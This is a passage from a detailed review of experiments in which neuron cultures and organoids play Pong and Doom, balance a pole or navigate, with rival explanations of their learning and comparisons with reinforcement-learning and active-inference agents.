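Whether the cultures learned is a separate question from whether they were sentient, and some critics of the sentience claim accepted that they had learned. In comments for the Science Media Centre (2022), Tara Spires-Jones agreed that the neurons had changed their responses to stimulation, but called these simple circuit responses and not "SciFi style intelligence in a dish". A blog post from The NESS (2022) called the claim of sentience misleading, but described the result as ordinary reinforcement, in which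 predictable stimulation reinforced random firing that happened to move the paddle the right way. The team's reply contains no new experiments or controls, so it adds nothing to the original paper's evidence on whether the cultures learned or what caused the learning.

### Four explanations of the same data

The NESS description is one of four explanations of why cultures improved with the full feedback. The team's own explanation is surprise minimisation, which requires the culture to have some model of its input and some way of connecting its activity with what happens seconds later.

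On the reinforcement account, the 100-hertz burst after a hit acts as a reward and strengthens whatever activity came just before it. The account does not require the random pulses to have any effect. It also does not explain why the burst should be rewarding, or what would take the place of dopamine in a culture of cortical cells. However, a reinforcer is defined by its effects, so an experimenter could establish that the burst is one without knowing how it works. The experimenter would test whether cultures also learn other responses when the burst is the only feedback.

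Avoidance of stimulation explains the result less well than it first seems to. After a hit, each of eight electrodes delivers 10 pulses in a tenth of a second, for a total of 80. A miss brings about 20 pulses over four seconds, if 5 hertz is the combined rate for all the electrodes, followed by four seconds of silence. Eight seconds of ordinary play contain 32 to 320 pulses, so a culture that acted to reduce the number of pulses should have learned to miss.

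Timing is a further problem for this account. DishBrain could deliver a pulse about 5 milliseconds after detecting a spike, so the burst after a hit could arrive early enough to weaken the connections that had produced the hit, under the plasticity rule that stimulation avoidance relies on. The first random pulse after a miss would arrive about a fifth of a second later on average, which is too late to weaken the connections that had produced the miss. The account can be right only if the strength of the pulses matters more than their number or timing, since the pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit.

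The last explanation is that the feedback acts directly on plasticity, which would not require the neurons to predict or value anything. Kagan and colleagues suggest this as a possible mechanism behind surprise minimisation. The regular burst may stabilise connections, and the random pulses may disrupt them. Strong and colleagues similarly describe earlier training of cultures as reward by reducing plasticity and punishment by increasing it.

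A small calculation shows how noise after misses could improve play. Suppose a culture's connections can have a good arrangement, which returns 60% of balls, or a poor one, which returns 30%. If both are equally likely at the start, the culture returns 45% of balls on average. A hit leaves the arrangement unchanged, while the noise after a miss replaces it with a good or poor one with equal probability. Good arrangements last longer because they lead to fewer misses. Eventually the culture spends 64% of its time in good arrangements and returns 49% of balls.

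These numbers are invented, but the gain of four percentage points is close to that of the real cultures (the human ones went from returning 46% of serves to 51%). A crude process that preserves successful behaviour and randomly changes the rest could therefore be enough to explain the result. This process resembles the stimulus regulation principle that Marom and Shahaf proposed for their cultures, except that here noise after a miss causes the drift.

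The weak point is the claim that the burst preserves connections. High-frequency stimulation often strengthens synapses, so the burst may change connections more than it preserves them. It also drives all eight electrodes at once, whereas the signal for the ball's position uses particular electrodes, so strengthening the connections that the burst activates would not obviously preserve the ones that guided the paddle. Removing the burst from the calculation above would not change the result, which comes entirely from disruption after misses.

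### What each explanation predicts

Three changes to the feedback would test whether the consequences of play matter. An experimenter could swap the signals, so that noise follows hits and the burst follows misses. They could instead deliver the original signals several seconds late. Or they could replay the bursts and noise from another culture's game, at times unrelated to the culture's own hits and misses, while still sending it live signals about the ball. The table also includes the silent condition, which removed both the burst and the noise.

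| Explanation | Silent condition | Swapped feedback | Delayed feedback | Replayed feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise minimisation | Weak improvement, or learns to miss, depending on its model | Learns to miss | Improves if its model covers the delay | No improvement |
| Reward from the burst | No improvement | Learns to miss | Little improvement | No improvement |
| Avoidance of strong pulses | Learns to miss | Learns to miss | Little improvement | No improvement |
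| Direct effects on plasticity | No improvement | Plays worse | Some improvement, if connections stay stable in the meantime | No improvement |

In the real silent condition, cultures did not improve significantly during a session. Reward from the burst and direct effects on plasticity both predict this, and surprise minimisation can accommodate it. None of the four explanations easily accounts for the silent cultures' advantage over cultures with no feedback. That advantage may not have come from learning.

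Swapping the feedback would be less decisive than it sounds. All four accounts predict worse play, including the plasticity account, whose calculation gives a fall from 45% to 40%. If the cultures still improved, all four would be in trouble. (A culture that avoided pulses by number would improve, since hits would now bring the quieter eight seconds, but it should have been learning to miss in the original game.)

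Delaying the feedback could distinguish the accounts, but only if someone first specified how long each process lasts. Reward learning needs a trace of the successful activity to survive until the burst arrives. Surprise minimisation needs a model that connects a miss with noise several seconds later. Under the plasticity account, the noise only has to arrive while the arrangement that caused the miss is still in place, which might be many seconds or even minutes. Learning that survived a long delay would therefore count somewhat against simple reinforcement, but a loss of learning would do little to distinguish the accounts, because any of the four processes might be short-lived.

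Replay is the most important missing control. It can show whether any of the four accounts is needed, but not which one, because all four predict no improvement under replay. DishBrain's control cultures received no stimulation, so the playing cultures may have improved because stimulation helped them in some general way, not because their feedback depended on their play. For example, Kagan and colleagues found that cultures with similar activity in their "up" and "down" regions had longer rallies, and very lopsided ones never did better than controls. If bursts and noise gradually evened out this activity, the paddle would get stuck less often, whatever the neurons learned. Overall firing did not rise during sessions, so a general increase in activity can't explain the improvement, but a change in its balance could.

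Experiments on the spinal cord show how such a control works in neural tissue. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, a review, describes rats whose spinal cords were cut high in the back so that the brain could not direct the legs. Some rats received a shock whenever a leg extended, and they gradually held the leg bent for longer. Each was paired with a rat that received the same shocks at the same times, whatever its own leg was doing. The paired rats did not learn, so the shocks alone were not enough. Further tests showed that the learning depended on the start of the shock, not its end. In the training of Shahaf and Marom's cultures, by contrast, the experimenters' signal was the end of stimulation.

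### Separating predictability from everything else

Even a successful replay experiment would not show which difference between the two signals caused the cultures to learn. The direct test is to match the signals' voltage, frequency, duration and electrodes and vary only the regularity of the pulses, as in the comparison of regular and irregular trains described earlier. If cultures learned to play with matched trains, neither the high frequency of the burst nor the high voltage of the noise could explain their learning.

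Another test of surprise would be to repeat the noise. After each miss, one group of cultures could receive a newly randomised series of pulses, and another group the same series every time. The physical disruption should be about equal, but a culture could learn to predict the repeated series, which would make misses less surprising. Surprise minimisation therefore predicts that the repeated series would gradually become less effective at teaching, while the plasticity account predicts little difference between the groups. The experimenter would first have to check that cultures can learn the series. Liu and Buonomano's slices took about a day to learn a single interval of less than half a second, so a short series and long training would be safer than a four-second series in a 20-minute game.

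Researchers could also test the plasticity account without the game. If bursts stabilise connections and noise disrupts them, a culture's response to a standard test pulse should change more after several minutes of noise than after several minutes of bursts. Kagan and colleagues reported more plasticity during play than at rest, but that comparison cannot separate the effects of noise and bursts, because playing cultures received both, along with signals about the ball.

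### Experiments since DishBrain

No published experiment appears to have had cultures play Pong with swapped, delayed or replayed feedback. Kagan and colleagues said they could not feasibly decouple their system to test delays. In *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023) made further recordings with 14 cultures in the stimulus condition, 15 in the silent condition and 12 with no feedback. These were the original three conditions, so the silent cultures again received neither the burst nor the noise.

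A more recent experiment removed the difference in amplitude between the two signals. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, stimulated a culture of human neurons with patterns representing handwritten zeros and ones. A program learned to identify the digits from the culture's responses, then stopped learning while the culture received feedback on each answer. The signals after correct and wrong answers had the same frequencies and durations as DishBrain's after hits and misses. The paper calls the 5-hertz signal after wrong answers unpredictable because its frequency is low compared with the neurons' usual activity, but it describes no randomness in the signal's timing. A steady 5-hertz train would be easy to predict, so learning from it would be poor evidence for surprise minimisation.

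The results do not strongly support any one explanation. With the best combination of encoding and decoding, accuracy was 91.9% without feedback and 95.6% with it. With the other four combinations, accuracy was lower with feedback, and in one case it fell from 85.9% to 62.1% (guessing would give 50%). Feedback that disrupts connections could cause such a fall, because the program had learned to read the culture's earlier responses. But the responses might also have drifted without feedback, and Schottlender and colleagues did not report a comparison in which the program kept answering without it. They also used a single culture and reported the best session for each combination, from 55 sessions for the best combination and between one and seven for each of the others.

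Cortical Labs has changed how it describes the feedback. *Embodied Neurocomputation*, which Kagan co-wrote, divides feedback into "reinforcing" signals, which encourage responses the designer wants, and "plasticity inducing" signals, which encourage the neurons to develop alternatives. These terms fit the reward and plasticity explanations at least as well as surprise minimisation, although the study did not test these explanations against each other.

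## Neural tissue trained by a reward-driven algorithm

In DishBrain, the feedback followed a fixed rule, so any learning had to happen in the cells. Some researchers have instead used a learning algorithm to choose the stimulation. Their software scores the tissue's performance, learns which stimulation tends to raise the score, and delivers that stimulation more often. The score is the algorithm's reward, but the tissue receives only electrical pulses. The score may rise because the tissue has learned, because the software has learned how to use the tissue, or both.

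In 2008, Douglas Bakkum, Zenas Chao and Steve Potter used a reward-driven algorithm to train cultures of rat cortex that steered a simulated animal. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, a companion study of a simulated network, lists the lack of behavioural drives as one advantage of cultures. The training program therefore had to supply the goal. It delivered a pattern of pulses whenever the animal moved the wrong way, and became more likely to reuse patterns that had led to better movement. The cultures learned to produce the chosen movement within tens of minutes. An effective series of pulses stopped working when Bakkum and colleagues replayed it regardless of what the culture was doing.

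DishBrain had no replay control of this kind. The replay result shows that the pulses alone were not enough. It does not show that the culture responded to the consequences of its actions, because a replay also stops the program from matching its pulses to the culture's current state. Bakkum and colleagues had found that different patterns of pulses worked at different times.

### Balancing a pole

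In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (posted in 2024, published in *Cell Reports* in 2026), Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues applied a similar method to organoids grown from mouse stem cells. The task, a standard one in reinforcement learning, is to balance a pole hinged to a simulated cart. The pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving to stay beneath it.

Robbins and colleagues prepared each organoid as follows:

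1. They recorded its spontaneous activity to find neurons that they could detect reliably.
2. They sent 50 pulses to each of these neurons and measured how often the others fired within the next 10 milliseconds.
3. They chose two neurons as inputs and two as outputs, preferring pairs with strong direct connections, and set others aside for training signals.

The organoid then controlled the cart for 15 minutes at a time, usually with 45 minutes of rest in between. Each attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. If no attempt in the first 15 minutes lasted longer than 10 seconds, the researchers chose different inputs and outputs.

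The two inputs received pulses at rates that depended on the pole's angle, θ:

rate 1 = [7 × (0.15 − sin θ)]²

rate 2 = [7 × (0.15 + sin θ)]²

With the pole upright, each input received about 1.1 pulses a second. When it tilted 16 degrees, one received 8.9 and the other 0.8. (The preprint's formula has the 7 outside the square, but its stated rates are correct only with the 7 inside.) The pulses carried no direct information about how fast the pole was falling.

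The software read the organoid's response by counting each output neuron's spikes in windows of 200 or 300 milliseconds. It smoothed the counts by adding 80% of the new count to 20% of the previous smoothed value. It then limited the difference between the two neurons' smoothed values to between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by 10 newtons to get the force on the cart. For example, if both values are 1 and the next window brings two spikes from one neuron and one from the other, the values become 1.8 and 1.0. The one extra spike then pushes the cart with 8 of the possible 10 newtons.

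### How the software chose which neurons to stimulate

The organoid received no training signal while it was balancing the pole. At the end of each attempt, the software compared the average length of the last five attempts with that of the last 20. If the five-attempt average was lower, the software stimulated some of the training neurons for 300 milliseconds. Otherwise, it did nothing.

In the adaptive condition, the software stimulated two training neurons, which it selected using a value for each electrode. After every attempt, it updated the values:

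new value = old value + 0.3 × (length of attempt − old value) × trace

The trace records how recently the software used the electrode. It rises by 1 when the software selects the electrode and shrinks to 30% of its size at each further update. Suppose ten electrodes all have a value of 20. The software stimulates two of them, and the next attempt scores 30. Their values rise by 0.3 × 10 × 1 = 3, to 23. An electrode that the software last used one update earlier has a trace of 0.3, so its value rises only to 20.9. The chance of selecting an electrode is proportional to its value, so it rises from 10% to about 11% for each of the two electrodes just stimulated. Over many attempts, the software more often selects electrodes that tend to precede longer balancing.

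The term in brackets is a simple reward prediction error. The software calculates it, stores its effects and acts on them. The organoid never receives this error, just about six pulses, and only after a run of poor attempts.

### Success rates

Robbins and colleagues counted a 15-minute cycle as proficient if at least a tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds. They set this threshold using simulated controllers that acted at random. The best of these controllers exceeded it about 1% of the time.

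| Condition | Training signal after poor runs | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | Five electrodes in random order | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | Two electrodes chosen by the software | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive throughout | Two electrodes chosen by the software | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), gives success rates of 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. These are percentages of cycles, not of attempts. The 46% seems to come from experiments that used only adaptive training. It nearly matches the last row of the table, and the data set Robbins (2025) released under the same title covers 432 cycles, the same total as the table. Comparing 22.8% with 4.4% is fairer because both rates come from experiments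 that alternated between conditions.

The difference is still large, with 21 of 92 cycles proficient compared with 3 of 68. The reported p-value of 0.001 probably overstates the evidence, because it treats cycles as independent. There were only 16 organoids (19 in the later data set), and Robbins and colleagues found that performance rose and fell over periods of several hours, so neighbouring cycles tended to be alike.

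The random and adaptive conditions also differed in the number of electrodes stimulated. At ten repetitions a second for 300 milliseconds, the five electrodes in the random condition deliver about 15 pulses, and the two in the adaptive condition deliver about six. Random stimulation might have done worse because it was too disruptive, rather than because of which electrodes were chosen. Stimulating random pairs would separate these possibilities, and replaying the pairs chosen for another organoid, as in Bakkum and colleagues' control, would also help.

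The result bears on the competing explanations of DishBrain. With ten training electrodes, a random sequence of five has a surprisal of 10.3 nats, while a pair has at most 4.5. If organoids improve to avoid unpredictable stimulation, the random signal should have trained them better than the pairs did. The same holds if they improve to avoid stimulation in general, since the random signal contained more pulses. But it trained them much worse. A direct effect on plasticity fits this result more easily, because particular pulses would change particular connections and the software would find the useful pulses. The evidence against surprise avoidance is limited, however, because these signals lasted less than a third of a second, whereas DishBrain's noise lasted four seconds.

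### What changed in the organoid

An organoid's success depended partly on its wiring before training. The strength of its direct connections explained about 45% of the variation in best performance between experiments. If the input for a leftward tilt already drives the output that pushes the cart left, the organoid will balance the pole to some extent by reflex.

Training probably also changed how the organoids responded. In a representative organoid, the output had little relation to the pole's angle early in a cycle, but later the organoid pushed the cart in a direction that suited the tilt. According to UC Santa Cruz, performance fell back to its starting level after the 45-minute rest. The software's estimates of which electrodes had helped could last longer, since Robbins and colleagues tracked them across several cycles. Better results late in an experiment could therefore come from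 those estimates, even if the tissue kept none of its training.

Ash Robbins describes the result as short-term learning, in which the researchers shift an organoid from one state to a target state. Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the study, draws the stronger conclusion that cortical tissue has an intrinsic capacity for adaptive computation. The tissue was adaptable and contained no dopamine, but the software supplied the goal, the score and the record of what had worked.

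Blocking receptors for glutamate, the chemical that carries most excitatory signals between neurons, could help to show whether training changes the synapses. APV would be a better drug for this test than NBQX. NBQX blocks most of the ordinary signals from the inputs to the outputs, so performance could collapse even if training worked without changing the synapses. APV leaves many of those signals intact while blocking much of the Hebbian strengthening, as in Isomura and colleagues' cultures.

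### When only the software needs to learn

*Reinforcement learning for closed-loop optimisation of spatiotemporal stimulation in patterned neuronal networks*, a 2026 preprint, shows how much an algorithm can achieve with tissue that hardly changes. The researchers grew neurons in tiny channels that restricted which cells could connect. They used reinforcement learning to search for pulses that made the network fire in a clockwise sequence around a ring, and gave the algorithm more reward for longer sequences.

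Every algorithm tested earned more reward than random stimulation did. The best pulses did not simply copy the clockwise pattern, so the software had learned something about how the network responded. The network's responses to stimulation stayed stable over hours. The reward could rise because the software learned which pulses to send, even if the neurons themselves did not learn.

Some responses also depended on the previous pulse. Algorithms that accounted for this could exploit it for certain pairs of pulses but did no better overall. A network can therefore retain traces of its recent past, which software can use, without any lasting change in its connections.

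### Human neurons and Doom

In early 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom on its CL1 device. Scientific American describes the play as clumsy, with the game character dying often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software that connected the cells to the game and published the code as *doom-neuron*, with notes on how it works.

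The game is too complicated for a fixed layout like DishBrain's, so two artificial neural networks translate between it and the cells. The code's documentation, DOOM Neuron, sets out the process:

1. An encoder converts the state of the game into pulses, choosing a frequency between 4 and 40 hertz and a current for each group of electrodes.
2. The neurons respond, and the device counts their spikes.
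3. A decoder multiplies the spike counts by a set of weights and uses the results to choose among 54 combinations of moving, turning and shooting.
4. The software calculates the reward, for example +200 for killing an enemy and −10 for taking damage.
5. After 2,048 steps, PPO adjusts the encoder, the decoder and a critic that estimates values.

The software can't calculate how a small change in a pulse would change the spikes, so it treats the encoder's choice of pulses as an action and makes that choice more likely if the reward was higher than the critic predicted. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) quotes a comment in the code that the CL1 device "performs NO computation". The comment refers to the program on the device, which only passes on pulses and spike counts while other computers do the learning.

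This arrangement could improve at the game even if the cells learned nothing. If stimulating electrode A always produces spikes at electrode B, the encoder could learn to stimulate A when an enemy is on the left, and the decoder could learn to turn left when B is active. The neurons would carry the signal from the screen to the action, but a wire between A and B would do the same job.

### Feedback to the cells

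The neurons also receive feedback through electrodes that the decoder does not read. In the settings listed by DOOM Neuron, a high-reward step triggers 30 pulses at 20 hertz on one set of electrodes, and a low-reward step triggers 90 pulses at 60 hertz on another. Killing an enemy triggers a further burst, and taking damage triggers irregular pulses at 5 hertz for four seconds, followed by four seconds of rest, as in DishBrain.

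The strength of this feedback depends on the critic's temporal-difference error, which the documentation calls surprise. This is a reward prediction error, not a measure of how improbable the input was. A kill normally triggers 40 pulses at 20 hertz. An error of 0.5 raises this to 44 pulses at 22 hertz, and an error of 8 raises it to 100 pulses at 50 hertz. A kill that the critic fully expects triggers only the basic burst, however unfamiliar that burst is to the cells.

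The demonstration therefore mixes the two accounts of learning. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs explained the feedback to Scientific American in terms of the free-energy principle, with cells learning to avoid signals they can't predict. But bad outcomes also bring more pulses than good ones, and an estimate of reward sets the strength of the pulses. Surprise minimisation, stimulation avoidance and reward learning would all predict better play. It also isn't clear how irregular the "unpredictable" pulses are. As listed in the documentation, the function that delivers feedback has a setting for unpredictability but builds an evenly spaced burst either way, so any irregularity would have to come from elsewhere in the code.

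### Separating the cells from the code

Cole included two controls, which replace the spike counts with zeros or random numbers before they reach the decoder. Cole reports that neither control produced any learning and concludes that the cells were doing the learning.

The controls do not support that conclusion. The decoder in the demonstration multiplies each count by a weight and adds no constant, so when the counts are all zero, every action scores zero whatever the weights are, and all 54 actions stay equally likely. With random numbers, the decoder can learn to favour some actions overall, but it can't respond to the game. Both controls stop information from the encoder reaching the decoder. They show that the decoder needed informative spikes, which neurons that did not change could also provide.

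*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes a journalist's test of the code without any neurons. In the main set of 451 episodes, the agent passed a modest threshold in 27% of episodes with the normal signal, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. Buntz takes this as a sign that the decoder does not simply ignore its input, but accepts that the test can't show whether living cells learn. The result also raises doubts about the controls, because the normal condition had no cells either and, as Cole notes, the development software supplied random spikes. A gap between the normal condition and the controls can therefore appear without neurons, perhaps because the simulated counts differ in size from the random numbers, or because results varied greatly between runs.

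Cole also froze the encoder during testing and found that the reward still improved. This is a better test because it removes one learner. But the decoder normally keeps learning, and Cole does not say whether it was also frozen. The notes include no scores or number of runs. The table shows which parts could still learn under each control.

| Control | Parts that can still improve the play |
| --- | --- |
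| Spike counts set to zero | None |
| Spike counts replaced with random numbers | Decoder, but only by favouring some actions overall |
| Encoder frozen | Decoder and cells |
| Encoder and decoder frozen | Cells |
| Both frozen, with feedback replayed from another session | Cells, but not by learning from their own results |

The strongest evidence would be that reward rises when both networks are frozen and the feedback is live, but not when the feedback comes from another session. Freezing the critic as well would keep the meaning of the feedback constant. To find out whether surprise mattered, the experimenter would still have to vary the regularity of the pulses separately from their number and strength.

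Scientific American reports that the hybrid system outperformed the algorithm running on its own, but gives no scores. How much this shows depends on what "on its own" means, because cutting the connection between the encoder and the decoder would handicap the algorithm. A fair comparison would connect the two directly, or through a simulated network with fixed responses, and give the algorithm as much training as the hybrid.

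### Dopamine as a chemical reward

All of these systems use electrical pulses as feedback, so their signals differ in predictability as well as in any value they may have for the cells. A chemical reward could avoid this problem. The Swiss company FinalSpark has built a system for human organoids in which a flash of ultraviolet light releases dopamine from molecules that hold it inactive. With such a system, an experimenter could deliver dopamine after a success while keeping the electrical input the same whether the cells succeed or fail.

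If the tissue then learned, avoidance of surprising electrical input could not explain it. The result would fit a three-factor rule with dopamine as the third factor. Dopamine can also change how readily neurons fire, so the experiment would need a second group that received the same doses at times unrelated to success. It would also need a control with flashes of light but no dopamine. The result might not settle the argument over active inference, since Friston and colleagues interpret dopamine as a signal of precision. But they would need to explain why raising precision after a success teaches the tissue to repeat it.

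### Connected organoids with no reward

A University of Tokyo study published in autumn 2026 trained organoids without a reward or feedback on performance, though it drew headlines about organoids that learned. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes the method. Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team grew human organoids on chips singly, in pairs and in threes, and let the grouped ones connect. Every day for two weeks, the team stimulated two sites 100 times each and recorded activity elsewhere on the chip. In the groups of three, the two sites were on different organoids, and the team recorded from the third.

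The researchers then used a machine-learning program to identify the stimulated site from the recorded activity. At first it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The responses became easier to tell apart in the groups of three, but not in single organoids or pairs. Some improvement might have come from chance variation, because the researchers had chosen sites whose responses were hard to distinguish, but that should have helped the single organoids and pairs too.

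The program only read the organoids' responses, so their activity had no effect on the stimulation they received. In this respect the study resembles Isomura and colleagues' work on hidden sources more than the pole-balancing experiment. It also did not test prediction, because an organoid can come to respond differently to two inputs without predicting which will come next. Ordinary plasticity, shaped by the layout of the three organoids, could produce that difference.

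## Which learns from fewer trials

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per trial, or per interaction with its environment. Deep reinforcement learning has a reputation for poor sample efficiency, partly because its networks usually start with random connections. Researchers have therefore tested whether cultures of neurons, or agents built on active inference, can learn the same task in fewer trials. In several comparisons they did, but they differed from the reinforcement learners in many ways besides whether they maximised reward or minimised surprise.

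### Seventy rallies of Pong

Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compared DishBrain's cultures with DQN, A2C and PPO. They used the larger set of DishBrain sessions described earlier. These averaged 69 rallies, so each algorithm played 70. After a search for good settings, the team trained each algorithm 150 times from different random connections, with each of three kinds of input:

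- **Image:** the difference between the last two frames, each 40 by 40 pixels.
- **Paddle and ball:** the change since the previous frame in four numbers, which are the ball's two coordinates and the positions of the paddle's top and bottom edges.
- **Ball only:** the ball's distance along the court and which of eight bands it is in, to resemble the signal from DishBrain's eight electrodes.

In minutes 6 to 20, both types of culture made more hits per rally than every algorithm, whatever its input. Only the cultures improved significantly on this measure. Their advantage was less clear on other measures. With the image input, the only significant difference in long rallies was between mouse cultures and PPO. With the ball-only input, A2C produced more long rallies than the human cultures.

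As the paper describes them, the two simpler inputs that should have made the comparison fairer both leave out essential information. A culture's electrodes signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle. The ball-only input gives the ball's position but not the paddle's. The paddle-and-ball input gives only changes in position, so a ball that rises by one pixel looks the same whether it is above or below the paddle. Neither input is enough to determine reliably which way the paddle should move. The image input is better because it shows a moving ball at its current position, although a paddle that stays still disappears from the image. All three algorithms did worse with the simpler inputs. Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that excess detail in the image did not hold the algorithms back, but the missing information could have cancelled out any benefit of simplicity.

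The conditions differed in other ways too. DQN makes some moves at random to explore, and these counted towards its score. Each algorithm started from scratch in every run, whereas the 24 cultures averaged more than ten sessions each, though they seemed to relearn the game every time.

All three algorithms overtook the cultures when given the image input and tens of thousands of rallies. A culture would need about 48 hours of continuous play to complete even 10,000 rallies, and more practice might not help if it does not retain what it learns. The result therefore concerns the first 70 rallies, when the algorithms had barely begun to learn. Khajehnejad and colleagues left model-based reinforcement learning, which often needs fewer trials, for future work.

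### An active-inference agent in the same game

The supplement to the 2024 preprint adds an active-inference agent. Its model has 37 positions for the ball along the court, eight across it and eight for the paddle, or 2,368 states in all. The agent learns which action to take in each state, using a number called risk, Γ. At each update, the tendency to repeat recent actions changes in proportion to

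1 − 2Γ

Risk starts at 0.55, which gives a factor of −0.1, so recent actions become slightly less likely. Risk falls towards zero when the agent reaches its goal. At zero the factor is +1, and recent actions become more likely.

The agent matched or beat the human neuron cultures with a memory of seven past steps, but not with a memory of three. Khajehnejad and colleagues see this as a reason to explore biologically inspired learning further. But the result is weak evidence for surprise minimisation, because they define reaching the goal as receiving a positive reward from the game. Risk therefore has the same function as reward in a three-factor rule, as it did in Isomura and colleagues' simulated mazes. The agent also had access to its paddle's position, which the algorithms with the ball-only input lacked.

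### Neurons following a scent

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, tested 26 human cultures on a navigation task. An agent moves around a grid of 6 by 6 squares in search of food, guided by a simulated scent. Each step works as follows:

1. A sensor detects whether the scent is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind.
2. A group of electrodes stimulates the culture at a rate that depends on the sensor. With one of the best settings, the three rates are 4, 22 and 40 hertz.
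3. The software counts spikes in three other regions of the array and compares each count with that region's usual activity. It turns left, moves forward or turns right, depending on which region is relatively most active.
4. The software calculates a reward, which is +2 for reaching food, −0.2 for hitting a wall, and otherwise the change in the strength of the scent.
5. If the reward is positive, the culture receives five regular bursts at 100 hertz. If it is zero or negative, the culture receives random pulses.

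This feedback combines the two theories. The neurons receive only regular or random stimulation, much as in DishBrain, but a reward function determines which. A culture that avoids surprise and one that is rewarded by the bursts should both learn to find food.

The reward function also limits what either could learn. Turning on the spot brings the agent no closer to the food, so even a correct turn earns zero reward and triggers random pulses. Only a forward move can earn the regular bursts. The best cultures improved mainly at moving forward at the right moments, as both theories would predict.

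### Choosing among 1,296 settings

Zhou and colleagues varied six features of the stimulation, such as its strength and maximum rate, in 1,296 combinations. They first tried these on 16 cultures, for 30 steps at a time. They then shortlisted 64 combinations, based on which had scored higher than 99% of games driven by simulated random spikes. They tested the shortlist on ten other cultures, repeating each combination four times. Five of these played 150 steps without a break, and the other five played five 30-step episodes with two-minute rests. Twelve combinations consistently beat the controls.

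With the best settings, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as DQN in the unbroken game and 1.25 times as much in the game with rests. They scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a baseline that replayed recordings of spontaneous activity. With these settings, 150 steps take 15 to 30 minutes, but the whole project took about 4,000 hours of play. The cultures learned from few trials partly because the experimenters had already used many trials to find settings that worked.

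The comparison with DQN uses the top few per cent of the cultures' settings and the same percentage of DQN's, which favours the learner with more variable scores. Suppose two learners both average 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05. If their scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% will average 0.57 for the first and 0.43 for the second, so the first will appear 1.3 times as good despite having the same overall average. Zhou and colleagues sensibly tested the shortlisted settings on new cultures, and report that they again produced learning. But they appear to have picked the final settings using the same results that they report, so luck could still have raised the scores.

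Selection could also create an apparent trend, as it could when Isomura and colleagues sorted their electrodes. With the top 1% of settings, the culture's action matched the scent on 39% of steps in the first episode and 53% in the fifth (chance would give 33%). With the bottom 1%, the match fell from 21% to 16%. Even if the cultures' responses only drifted at random, ranking them by score would put improving cultures at the top and declining ones at the bottom. The average trend across all runs would be a better test of learning.

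### What the controls can show

For the permuted control, Zhou and colleagues took the recordings from the best runs, assigned the three regions to different actions and scored them again. Under the five wrong assignments, the match in the fifth episode averaged 29%. They conclude that performance depended on the correct assignment. But this average follows from arithmetic. Any given region corresponds to the correct action in exactly two of the six possible assignments, so the six percentages always add up to 200. If the correct assignment scores 52.8%, the other five must average

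(200 − 52.8) / 5 = 29.4%

The average for the wrong assignments must therefore fall whenever the score for the correct one rises, whatever caused the rise, so the individual assignments are more informative. Swapping left and right while leaving forward unchanged preserved about two thirds of the improvement, which confirms that the cultures had mostly learned when to go forward.

The medium-only control used the same settings on chips without cells. The match stayed between 7% and 10%, so the electronics alone could not have produced the cultures' scores. These results are so far below chance that they suggest the software kept choosing the same few actions when it had no spikes to count. Neither control shows that the feedback caused the improvement. Showing that would require the replayed-feedback control, which DishBrain also lacked.

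DQN could have performed better if it had been allowed to store and reuse its experience, as it normally does. The team tried about 9,500 settings for it but let it learn from each step only once, to match the cultures. DQN needed at least four times as many episodes as the cultures to equal their score. With up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75% of the maximum.

The task hardly needs a neural network. It has three sensor readings and three actions, so a learner could keep a table of nine values. In 150 steps, it could try each pairing almost 17 times on average. Zhou and colleagues excluded tables because tables do not capture the learning dynamics of neural networks, but a table is an obvious baseline for a study of which learner needs the fewest trials.

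### AXIOM and its built-in objects

Both studies compared living tissue with model-free algorithms. The tissue already had connections, changed them by its own rules and had an unknown objective, so any of these could explain a difference in learning speed. Comparing two programs removes some of this uncertainty, because their designers know what each one contains.

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, built an active-inference agent for simple video games. They compared it with BBF (model-free) and DreamerV3 (model-based), two reinforcement learners designed to need relatively few trials. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps per game.

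AXIOM uses no neural networks. Its model assumes that the screen shows objects, that objects of the same colour and shape behave alike, and that they move in a few simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. The agent learns when objects switch from one pattern to another, for example on contact, and which events bring reward. If no existing component of the model explains an observation well, the agent adds one. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge components that make similar predictions.

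To choose an action, AXIOM imagines up to 512 plans, each 32 steps long. It scores each step of a plan as

predicted reward + 0.1 × expected information gain

and adds up the scores, with later steps counting slightly less. An expected gain of 10 nats is therefore worth one point of reward. The table gives each agent's average total reward over ten runs, with two reduced versions of AXIOM in the last columns.

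| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
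| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
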